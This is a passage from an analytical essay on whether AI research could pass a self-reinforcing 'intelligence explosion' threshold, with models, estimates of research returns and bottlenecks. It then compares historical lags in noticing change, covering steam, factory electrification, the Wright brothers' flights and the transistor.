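with a different constant k. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The control parameter is the ratio r = λ/β, and its critical value is 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the names "foom" and "fizzle" for the two sides.

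In this literature, r can mean either the ratio λ/β or, as in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the threshold is the same, but the values are not comparable. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

### Either side of the critical value

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last (a factor of 2^(−0.2)). If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last (a factor of 2^(0.2)).

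| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Twentieth doubling | 0.9 months | 12 months | 167 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

When λ is 1.2, the doubling times in years form the series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7. A would therefore double infinitely many times within about 7.7 years, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. When λ is 0.8, A also grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

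The ratio r determines which side of the threshold the research is on, but not its pace. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years. A λ of 0.6 is also within Jones's limit, unlike a λ of 1.2. An effective λ above 1 is conceivable for AI, because better software might make each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper.

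### Crossing without a jump

As r passes 1, the only change is that the growth rate goes from falling slightly to rising slightly. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two and a half days longer than a year when λ is 0.99, and two and a half days less when λ is 1.01. This difference would be too small to measure in real research, where the size of each improvement is itself a rough estimate. The transition is continuous and has an exact critical value, like the one in the random network.

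Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion from a model that includes delay. His "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement raises later research productivity with how fast further progress gets harder. It is in effect λ/β times the fraction of the gain that survives testing and reaches the next model. When it is above 1, a small head start grows from one development cycle to the next, but the length of the cycle limits how fast. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle lasts half a year, a head start takes about 1.9 years to double, even with unlimited research effort.

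Burtsev also shows that fast progress is poor evidence that the threshold has been crossed, because more money and researchers speed up development on either side of it. In his illustrative scenarios, AGI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96 if AI gives no help with research. Weak feedback that never reaches the threshold brings these dates forward to about 21 and 74 years. In another scenario, the loop rises modestly above the threshold of 1 and drops back below it well before AGI, which arrives after 13 years. In the most extreme one, AGI takes four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months more. He picked the inputs to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts. The scenarios do illustrate that feedback below the threshold can bring superintelligence forward by decades, and that a loop can cross the threshold and return without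 an obvious takeoff.

Companies may also cross the threshold together when neither would cross it alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results, tools and departing staff. In Burtsev's model, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 and enough to sustain an acceleration. An inspector who measured each company separately would miss this.

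### What ends the fast case

Ord is not sure that anybody in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. The usual view is that the equation fits for a while, until some factor it leaves out becomes dominant. Software efficiency may have a limit, in which case the curve is the early part of an S-curve.

Another limit is the time it takes to go once round the loop, which Ord calls the *generation time*. In the table, the twentieth doubling takes less than a month, and the fortieth would take under two days. Each new system still needs to be trained and checked before it can design the next. Ord proves that if this takes a fixed time, there can be no singularity, however large each improvement is. For a singularity to occur, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

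The singularity also depends on the form of the equation. Jones's equation contains only powers of A, and any power that makes growth faster than exponential also produces a singularity. Ord gives an alternative in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time, although it still outgrows every exponential. No data from the slow early part of the curve could distinguish the two equations, so a forecast of a singularity in AI depends heavily on the choice of formula.

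### Work that stays slow

In the models so far, AI does all the research. If it does only 90% of the work, measured by the time that work used to take people, research can speed up at most tenfold, the ceiling mentioned earlier. When AI works s times as fast as people, a project that used to take one year takes 0.1 + 0.9/s years, so research goes 5.3 times as fast at s = 10 and 9.2 times as fast at s = 100.

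The loop therefore weakens as AI gets faster, because work that AI doesn't do takes up more and more of the remaining time. If λ = 1.2 and β = 1, as before, and s rises in proportion to A, then with 90% of the work automated the loop stays above the threshold only until AI is 1.8 times as fast as people. This limit rises to about 20 times with 99% automated and about 200 times with 99.9%. Full automation removes it. How long the acceleration lasts therefore depends on the last few per cent of the work.

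In practice the automated share will rise as AI improves, so the loop may strengthen and weaken several times. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". The loop might weaken because AI greatly improves one part of the training process while another part stays the same and comes to account for most of the cost. It might also weaken because the part that AI improves is close to its ceiling. For example, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect version can only double its speed.

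They also describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The experiment covered only one narrow task and one generation of agents, but the result is what we would expect if the agents were good at finding easy improvements and then ran out of them.

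### Compute

AI researchers also need compute for experiments, and a better program does not create more chips. A common assumption is that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.4, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ/2 − β). λ/β now has to exceed 2 to pass the threshold. If labour's exponent is a third instead of a half, the ratio has to exceed 3. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of compute that cleverer design cannot reduce, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing. The threshold then disappears, and the supply of chips determines how fast research proceeds.

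Compute could also matter because some of the best algorithms of recent years bring large gains only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which better algorithms add nothing once they have outgrown the compute available for training. They also suggest that this may be too pessimistic, since companies could afford large runs and may have found algorithms that suit them for that reason. AI limited to a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that bring gains without larger runs.

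However, more capable AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips, creating a second feedback loop. Together, the two loops could pass the threshold even if neither would alone. The second loop is slower because it depends on construction and power generation.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β separately, but we can estimate their ratio, r = λ/β, if A has been growing at a steady rate. In that case, the increase in research effort must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A. Therefore r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort.

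In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought published estimates based on this ratio, using a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If β is 1, each doubling takes about 50% longer than the last when the ratio is 0.4, and about a sixth as long as the last when it is 3.6.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that earlier estimates for computer vision, game-playing systems and language models all leave a substantial probability that r is above 1. But they calculated that compute bottlenecks could cut these estimates of r to about a third, which would put them below 1. They consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and want companies to run experiments because more analysis of the same history is unlikely to settle the question.

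Cunningham and colleagues tried a different route, multiplying three quantities that together must exceed 1:

- The first is r itself. They put it at about 1, since algorithms were becoming roughly three times as efficient each year while staff and experimental compute also roughly tripled.
- The second is how much capability rises when software gets more efficient. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, and got a value of about 6.5.
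- The third is how much one extra point on that index adds to research effort. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They had only a rough figure for the third quantity. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, the loop would be at a bit more than half the required strength.

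This figure is probably too high for the period as a whole, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the survey covers only the part of research that people do. It may also be too low for the present, because an average since early 2025 hides any recent rise. But the first quantity is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that replaces threefold, r becomes about 2.1, the requirement falls to about 7% a point, and the same survey puts the loop above the threshold. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than before, r is lower than 1 and the requirement is higher. So the calculation doesn't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on. Two of the paper's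 authors called it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Cotra's extrapolation and Ord's doubts

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, infers how much AI is helping research from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been improving about twice as fast as the year before. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grew no faster than before, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps up to three. Under the square-root assumption, the research labour behind it must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If this acceleration feeds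 on itself, Cotra writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

The square-root assumption makes the labour gain look large, but it also makes the loop harder to sustain, because it raises the threshold from 1 to 2 when compute is fixed. Cotra also points out that the help from AI has to keep growing just to keep progress at its new speed. A company whose rate of progress doubled and then stayed there would have benefited greatly from AI without a self-sustaining acceleration.

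If the twelvefold gain had come from the same 16 points of capability as in the earlier calculation, each point would be worth between 15% and 16%, almost exactly the requirement. The newer models presumably score higher, so each point would be worth less, and the figure is again self-reported. But it suggests that the loop has been getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues expected.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is possible but unlikely, partly because he doubts that coding is what holds AI research back. Researchers also decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and occasionally invent a new kind of architecture. In mid-2026 he thought AI had yet to show these strategic abilities. He notes that AI has improved fastest in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Even if AI could do everything a researcher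 does, progress might still level off as the problems become more complex. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, though he cannot rule out that it will come within nine months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a related objection to the standard model. If A only measures efficiency, the model implies that enough weak researchers can match a great one, and that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. That is hard to believe. If it is false, a company cannot make up for an ability its AI lacks by running more copies. Once the AI has that ability, though, the number of copies would matter a great deal.

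Some evidence counts against Ord on research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Making good decisions within a project may still be easier than inventing an architecture, on which there is little public data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, found that existing tests mostly cover software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI comes up with ideas or chooses between them.

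A doubling in the pace of progress is consistent with both Cotra's view and Ord's. Cotra's starting point already includes Anthropic's current bottlenecks, so Ord's objection has to be that the slow parts of research will matter more from here on, not that coding is too small a part of research for its automation to matter. If AI speeds up two-thirds of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, research can become at most three times as fast, and it would pass through double speed on the way, as it would in an explosion. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the pace keeps rising with each new model while compute keeps growing at the same rate.

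## Steam and electricity: changes dated long afterwards

It is hard to tell an acceleration from steady growth, even long afterwards. Economic historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began to raise British output per head, and whether it was a revolution at all. They have better figures for American factories' switch from steam to electricity, which brought its big gains about forty years after the first power stations. In both cases people at the time could see the new machines, but could not have given the dates that historians now give.

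### The name "Industrial Revolution"

The term "industrial revolution" came from France. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, found that French writers of the 1820s and 1830s used *révolution industrielle* to compare spinning machines and steam engines with their country's political revolutions. The economist Adolphe Blanqui applied the term to England in 1837. In 1845 Friedrich Engels became the first to describe the industrial revolution as a single event of great importance for England, and he said it had created the proletariat.

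English writers hardly used the term "industrial revolution". According to Coleman, this was partly because "revolution" made English readers think of the violence in France, and "industry" still usually meant hard work. John Stuart Mill wrote of "a complete industrial revolution" in 1848, but only in passing, and in later editions he toned it down to "a sort of industrial revolution". The term caught on in English only after Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject at Oxford in 1881 and 1882. His lectures came out in 1884, after his death and about a century after the changes he described.

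Some people noticed the change without having a name for it. *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) quotes Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1806 that the recent progress of British manufactures "exceeds all credibility". In 1820 the reformer Robert Owen described an enormous increase in productive power over the previous half century, and added that nobody had the data to estimate it accurately.

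The leading economists expected growth to run out. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, points out that Adam Smith saw Britain as following the Netherlands, a richer country that seemed close to its "full complement of riches". In other words, Smith thought British growth was the early part of an S-curve. Wrigley considers this a sensible reading of the evidence. In 1800, about 40% of English working men still worked on the land, a share the Dutch had reached in the 1670s. When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, British output per head had barely risen since 1760, on modern estimates, so there was little growth for him to overlook.

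### How the revolution slowed down

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in which growth in British output per head sped up sharply after about 1785, which gave a date for the Industrial Revolution. Two decades later, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated the figures, and most of the acceleration disappeared. Harley found in *British Industrialization Before 1841* that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates indicated.

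The table gives some of the older and newer figures, from Wrigley and from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). "Productivity" here means *total factor productivity*, the part of growth left after subtracting the effect of extra labour and capital.

| | Older estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise in output per head, 1760–1831 | 87% | 29% |
| Productivity growth in the early 19th century | 1.3% a year (1800–30) | 0.3% a year (1780–1831) |
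| Productivity growth in the mid-19th century | 0.8% a year | 0.75% a year (1831–73) |

In the older figures, productivity growth surges after 1800 and then falls back, whereas in the revised figures it rises modestly after about 1830 and stays at the higher rate. A historian who dates the revolution by productivity would therefore place it about thirty years later using the revised figures.

Estimates of national growth depend heavily on how much weight each industry gets. An industry that grows by 8% a year adds 0.8 percentage points to national growth if it makes up a tenth of the economy, but only 0.16 points if it makes up a fiftieth. Cotton grew very fast from a small base, and Crafts thought it alone might account for half of all productivity gains in manufacturing.

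The revision hardly changed the estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century, so slower growth before then implies that Britain started out richer than previously estimated. Output per head in 1760 was 53% of its 1831 level on the older figures and 78% on the newer ones. Britain must therefore have pulled ahead of most of Europe before it had many factories, which has led historians to look for the turning point much earlier.

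Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, analysed annual estimates from 1270 to 1913. They found no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s and then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it.

### What steam added

The steam engine is the usual symbol of the Industrial Revolution, and James Watt patented his improved version in 1769. Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. His method multiplies the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income going to the owners of steam engines, then adds the savings from engines becoming cheaper to run. He did a similar calculation for railways.

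| Period | Growth in steam power per worker, per year | Steam engines' share of national income | Added to annual growth by stationary engines | Added by engines and railways together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| 1800–30 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| 1830–50 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.04 points | 0.20 points |
| 1850–70 | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.12 points | 0.38 points |
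| 1870–1910 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.14 points | 0.21 points |

Steam power per worker grew almost exponentially, by roughly 4% or 5% a year, for a century and a half. Its effect on the economy was tiny at first mainly because there was so little of it. Even in 1830, steam engines supplied about 160,000 horsepower in total, only as much as waterwheels did.

The engines also had to improve. For a mill in a district with cheap coal, the annual cost of a horsepower of steam was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Most of the saving came from high-pressure steam, which did the same work with far less coal. Textile mills could not use it profitably until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

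The length of the lag therefore depends partly on what we choose to measure. Crafts's working paper put steam's greatest effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, while the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), gives "about a hundred years". Both figures fit a peak between 1850 and 1870. But if we measure from the new boiler, the lag is no more than 30 years. Leaving out the railways moves the peak to after 1870.

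Growth accounting of this kind omits *spillovers*, the gains that steam brought to people who didn't own or run the engines. Crafts argues that these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed cities like Manchester to grow. After 1850 they may have been much larger, which would strengthen his conclusion that steam mattered most in the later period. We also can't use this method to work out how fast Britain would have grown without steam.

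### Historians who still see a break

Berg and Hudson reply that national averages hide the change. Their best example is woollen cloth. National output rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, while Yorkshire's share of it rose from about 20% to about 60%. If national output went from 100 to 250, Yorkshire's went from 20 to 150, and the other regions' combined output went from 80 to 100. They argue that Yorkshire could not have achieved this more than sevenfold increase by extending its old methods, and that it needed new ways of organising work, selling cloth and obtaining credit.

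They also distrust the revised figures. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, metal goods, chemicals and engineering. He weighted the sectors using tables of occupations whose compiler warned of errors of up to 60% for large groups. The tables came mostly from burial records, which seldom give an occupation for women or children. Yet women and children did a growing share of the work in manufacturing, and employers often tried out new machines and methods on them first.

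Berg and Hudson also argue that productivity may look worst when change is fastest, because workers are still learning and early machines break down or soon become obsolete. This is plausible, but it makes their case harder to test. If productivity grows slowly during a revolution, historians need some other measurement to tell a revolution from ordinary stagnation. The wide margins of error don't prove a sharp break either. Berg and Hudson's regional evidence is more persuasive, and it is compatible with Crafts's figures because it concerns how differently people in certain places and trades came to work, while Crafts measures how quickly the average Briton's output rose.

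Wrigley accepts that growth was slow and looks for the turning point in energy. Before coal, people got nearly all their heat, food and muscle power from plants. He estimates that the United Kingdom's plants could theoretically capture at most the equivalent of about 40 million tons of coal a year, much of which was out of reach. In the early nineteenth century, British mines were already producing more than 20 million tons of coal a year. By 1913 they produced 287 million, about seven times the theoretical maximum from plants.

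So on Wrigley's account, the important development was that Britain's growth did not slow as the Dutch economy's had in the late seventeenth century. Coal, and later the steam engine, removed the limit that Smith expected Britain to reach. Growth need not speed up when a limit disappears, so Smith could not have detected the change even with perfect statistics on output. He might have found a hint of it in records of coal production, but he could not have dated it from them, because coal had been replacing wood in one trade after another since the seventeenth century.

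### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing so slowly when American companies had bought so many computers. Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, answered that much the same thing had happened with electricity. History News Network's summary of his argument dates the first generating stations in New York and London to 1881. Gould (1946), in *Electric Light and Power*, dates Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the first to produce and distribute electricity commercially, to 1882. About twenty years later, in 1900, an observer would have found little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

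The reason lay in how factories distributed power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the arrangement that electricity replaced. One steam engine or waterwheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

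At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement was convenient if cheap water power was available some distance away, but it did not change how people worked inside the mill.

In *group drive*, which came next, each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A manager could now shut down one department while running another, and put related machines together. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but this made little difference to total costs, because fuel was usually 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product.

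With *unit drive*, every machine had its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines, because it required much more motor capacity. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so one motor of moderate size could serve them all. Separate motors each had to handle their own machine's maximum load, and their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a shared motor.

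Factories adopted unit drive because it improved how the rest of the factory worked. Once the shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, move them when the work changed, and run cranes overhead. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had often gained 20% to 30% in output with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

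Some engineers understood the benefits about two decades before those benefits showed up in national statistics. Many factories were slow to follow. Group drive still had defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept a motor on its old line shaft until 1962. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the earlier version of his paper, David calls this kind of transition "path-dependent", meaning that the outcome depends on what people have already built.

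### The surge of the 1920s

The following figures for American manufacturing come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The first column is the share of power for driving machinery that came from electric motors. The other two are indexes, set at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
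|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.3% a year between 1889 and 1919, then by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. By 1929 it had reached a level that the earlier trend would not have produced for about another 32 years. Over the next 25 years it grew by about 2% a year, so the 1920s brought both a large one-off gain and a smaller, lasting increase in the growth rate.

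The date of the change depends on which column is used. Motors spread most between 1909 and 1919, when output per hour was growing as slowly as ever. Output per unit of capital fell for forty years before it began to rise. An economist in 1919 who looked only at that column could have concluded that electrification was making factories less efficient.

The turn in productivity came when motors had just passed half of all factory power, but with one country and one measurement per decade, we cannot tell whether that share was a critical value or the timing was a coincidence. Some feedback might have produced a critical value, since cheaper power from large stations made motors more attractive, and by 1917 the electricity companies had more generating capacity than the factories did. But most of what a factory gained from rearranging its machines did not depend on how many other factories had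 done the same.

The electric share also includes motors that were only turning old line shafts, so it overstates how many factories had changed their layout. This helps explain why Crocker's gains of 20% to 30% did not show up in national output in 1900. If factories making 5% of the country's goods had raised their output by 25%, national manufacturing output would have risen by little more than 1%, spread over many years.

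### Disputes about David's account

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration after the First World War to a new kind of factory based on electric power. The timing fits, but the size of the surge suggests that other causes mattered as well. Output per hour rose by 72% in the 1920s. If every factory had achieved the largest of Crocker's typical gains within that decade, it would have risen by only 30%.

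Devine mentions one of the other causes, the spread of large companies under professional managers. In the early 1920s the Ford Motor Company cut the time between mining the ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4. The American labour market also changed after the war. These explanations overlap, because a manager who wanted a smooth flow of work needed machines that could stand anywhere. Historians therefore can't neatly divide the 72% among these explanations.

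Other critics doubt that the history of electricity is a good guide to computers. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology was a lesser invention than electricity and would not have comparable results. Jovanovic and Rousseau found the two eras "strikingly similar" in several respects. They expected growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to be higher than in the 1950s and 1960s, but American growth in the century's first quarter was lower. David defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* against sceptics who thought that the spread of electricity had little in common with the spread of computers.

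Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, questioned whether there had been a puzzle at all, and argued that information technology was already contributing a good deal to growth before 1995. According to the estimates he used, computers, software and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, half of the total of 1.36, even though Solow could not see their effect in the productivity statistics. Total growth was low because everything else contributed so little. Crafts suggested that the real paradox was why people had expected so much so soon.

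### How far the lags generalise

Steam and electricity show that a technology can be decades old and clearly working before it has much effect on a national economy. Weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that a new technology will never matter, though they are no evidence that it will. Historians study steam and electricity because they turned out to be important, and many inventions that came to nothing would have had equally weak figures at the start.

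The two cases do not show that every technology must be as slow. Steam was delayed until boilers improved, and unit drive until manufacturers rebuilt or replaced their factories. A technology that improves faster, or fits more easily into what people already own, could have large effects sooner. Information technology's 0.68 points a year was well above the 0.38 of steam's best period. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement of computer chips. Showing whether lags are getting shorter in general would require surveys of many technologies, not just three famous ones.

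Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow change from AI partly on the history of electricity, but AI does not need new buildings, and much of it runs on computers that businesses already have. Even so, a company that gives its staff an AI assistant without changing any of its procedures is in much the same position as the mill in Taftville. Crocker's reports suggest that the first good evidence of AI's effects may come from comparing individual companies, well before national productivity figures change.

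## Flight, the transistor and the nuclear reactor: datable events and when people noticed

Historians disagree by decades about when steam and electricity began to matter, but they can date the first aeroplane flight, the first transistor and the first nuclear reactor to the day. People noticed these three events at very different speeds. Doubts about the Wright brothers lasted more than four and a half years, until they flew publicly in France. Bell Telephone Laboratories announced the transistor about six months after demonstrating it in private, but vacuum tubes went on selling in huge numbers for over a decade. The physicists who built the first reactor knew within minutes that it worked, because they had calculated what their instruments would show, but the public didn't learn of it until 1945.

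### The Wright brothers, 1903 to 1908

On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights in a powered machine near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against a strong wind. Later that day a gust overturned and wrecked the machine.

According to *Collecting Wright Brother First Flight Magazines* (2025), many newspapers reported the Wright brothers' first flights within days, contrary to the popular story that the press ignored them, but most got the news wrong. A reporter in Norfolk, Virginia, heard about the flights from a telegraph operator and wrote about them without speaking to anybody who saw them. Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* reprints part of the article, in which the machine flies three miles and its inventor cries "Eureka". The brothers published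 a correction three weeks later.

An editor in the Wright brothers' home town of Dayton, Ohio, turned down the true story, saying that a flight of 57 minutes might have been news, but not one of 57 seconds. The flight had actually lasted 59 seconds, but the telegram reporting it contained an error. His decision was more reasonable than it sounds, because Alberto Santos-Dumont had already flown a powered airship round the Eiffel Tower, and few editors understood why flying a heavier-than-air machine was a different achievement.

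The Wrights spent the next two years improving their machine in flights over a cow pasture outside Dayton. They invited reporters in May 1904, but the engine misfired, the machine flew about sixty feet at best, and the reporters did not return.

| Date | What the Wrights did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903 | Flew for 59 seconds | Short newspaper reports, mostly inaccurate |
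| 20 September 1904 | Flew a full circle | An eyewitness account in a beekeeping magazine, January 1905 |
| 5 October 1905 | Flew 24 miles in 38 minutes | A little local coverage, then doubts in *Scientific American* |
| 8 August 1908 | Flew for 1 minute 45 seconds near Le Mans, France | Acclaim in the French press |

The flight that convinced the French lasted less than a twentieth as long as the Wrights' flight of October 1905, but it was more persuasive because reporters from Paris and members of the French Aéro Club saw it. The Wrights' airplane had improved fastest between 1903 and 1905, when hardly anyone was watching. The length of their best flight doubled about every four months in those years, and it is hard to say when the airplane became practical.

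### Disbelief and secrecy

In June 1904, Scientific American (1904) described the Kitty Hawk flight as successful. A year and a half later, its article *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (1906) doubted the long flights of 1905, arguing that American reporters would have found out if anybody had made such sensational experiments. This argument is reasonable if reporters are looking, but the Dayton editors didn't believe the story either, so their silence wasn't evidence of whether the flights had happened.

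The magazine then wrote to people the Wrights had named as witnesses. In April 1906 it published *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, which now treated the long flights as real and gave the brothers' own count of 160 flights averaging a mile each. The *New York Herald* had been unsure in February, writing that the Wrights were "either fliers or liars", as quoted in Air & Space magazine's *The Airplane Changed Our Idea of the World*.

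In January 1905 the Wrights offered their machine to the US Army, in a letter that mentioned 105 flights during the previous year. The army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that the machine did not seem to have reached practical operation. In October 1905, less than three weeks after the 24-mile flight, the board decided to do nothing more until somebody produced a machine that could fly level and carry an operator. The British had been quicker to show interest. One of their officers visited Dayton in November 1904, and the War Office asked for terms the following February, although it never bought an aeroplane from the Wrights.

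Historians disagree about how far the Wrights were to blame for the public's slowness to notice their flights. Tom Crouch, a biographer of the brothers, writes in Smithsonian magazine's *1908* that they stopped flying for two and a half years after 1905 because they feared that others would copy the machine before they had a patent and a signed contract. According to East Carolina University, they were avoiding the press even in 1904 and 1905. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, blamed disbelief instead, and thought that journalists had invented the brothers' secrecy to excuse themselves. Kelly was the Wrights' authorised biographer, and as a young reporter near Dayton he had himself dismissed reports of their flights.

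Until October 1905, disbelief seems to explain the lack of notice better than secrecy does. The pasture where the Wrights flew lay beside two roads and an electric railway, and passengers who had seen the machine fly went to a Dayton newspaper to ask why it had printed nothing about it. After that, secrecy mattered more. When a British military attaché asked to see a flight in November 1905, the Wrights offered him witnesses to interview but refused to fly for him until his government was ready to sign a contract. A careful sceptic in 1907 therefore had to rely on testimony, without seeing a flight.

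Other people were flying by the time Wilbur flew in France in August 1908. Henry Farman had won a prize that January for a circular flight of one kilometre, so Parisians already knew that powered flight was possible. They learned from Wilbur's flights that the Wrights were far ahead.

### The transistor, 1947 to the 1960s

A transistor is a small piece of semiconductor that amplifies or switches an electric current. Earlier radios and computers did this with vacuum tubes, or valves, which were larger, used more power and needed time to warm up. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the transistor in secret on 23 December 1947 and announced it on 30 June 1948. *The New York Times* gave it four and a half inches at the bottom of page 46, according to the Associated Press article *It's Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched* (1987).

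Readers of that item learned that the device had "several applications in radio where a vacuum tube ordinarily is employed", as quoted by the IT History Society. This was accurate. According to PBS, the press conference was long and technical, and the speakers said little about future uses beyond replacing vacuum tubes. But Blattenberger's *1st Newspaper Appearance of Transistor Invention Announcement* reports that New Jersey's *Madison Eagle*, a newspaper near the laboratory, put the transistor on its front page under a headline suggesting that it could revolutionise radio.

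Specialists needed little more time to recognise the transistor's importance. Scientific American's *Transistor Boom Begins after Engineers Abandon Cat Whiskers* (August 1951) called it certain that transistors would replace valves almost everywhere. But the replacement took much longer than a reader might have guessed. The table gives American manufacturers' sales in millions. The valve figures come from The Radio Annual (1964), and the transistor figures for 1954 and 1955 come from Dukat (1956), in *The Transistor in Industry*. The 1959 transistor figure follows from a forecast in Weekly Television Digest (1960).

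| Year | Transistors | All valves | Valves for new equipment | Replacement valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | not available | 383 | 301 | 69 |
| 1954 | 1.3 | 385 | 247 | 115 |
| 1955 | 3.6 | 480 | 289 | 151 |
| 1959 | about 85 | 433 | 228 | 171 |
| 1962 | not available | 361 | 190 | 134 |

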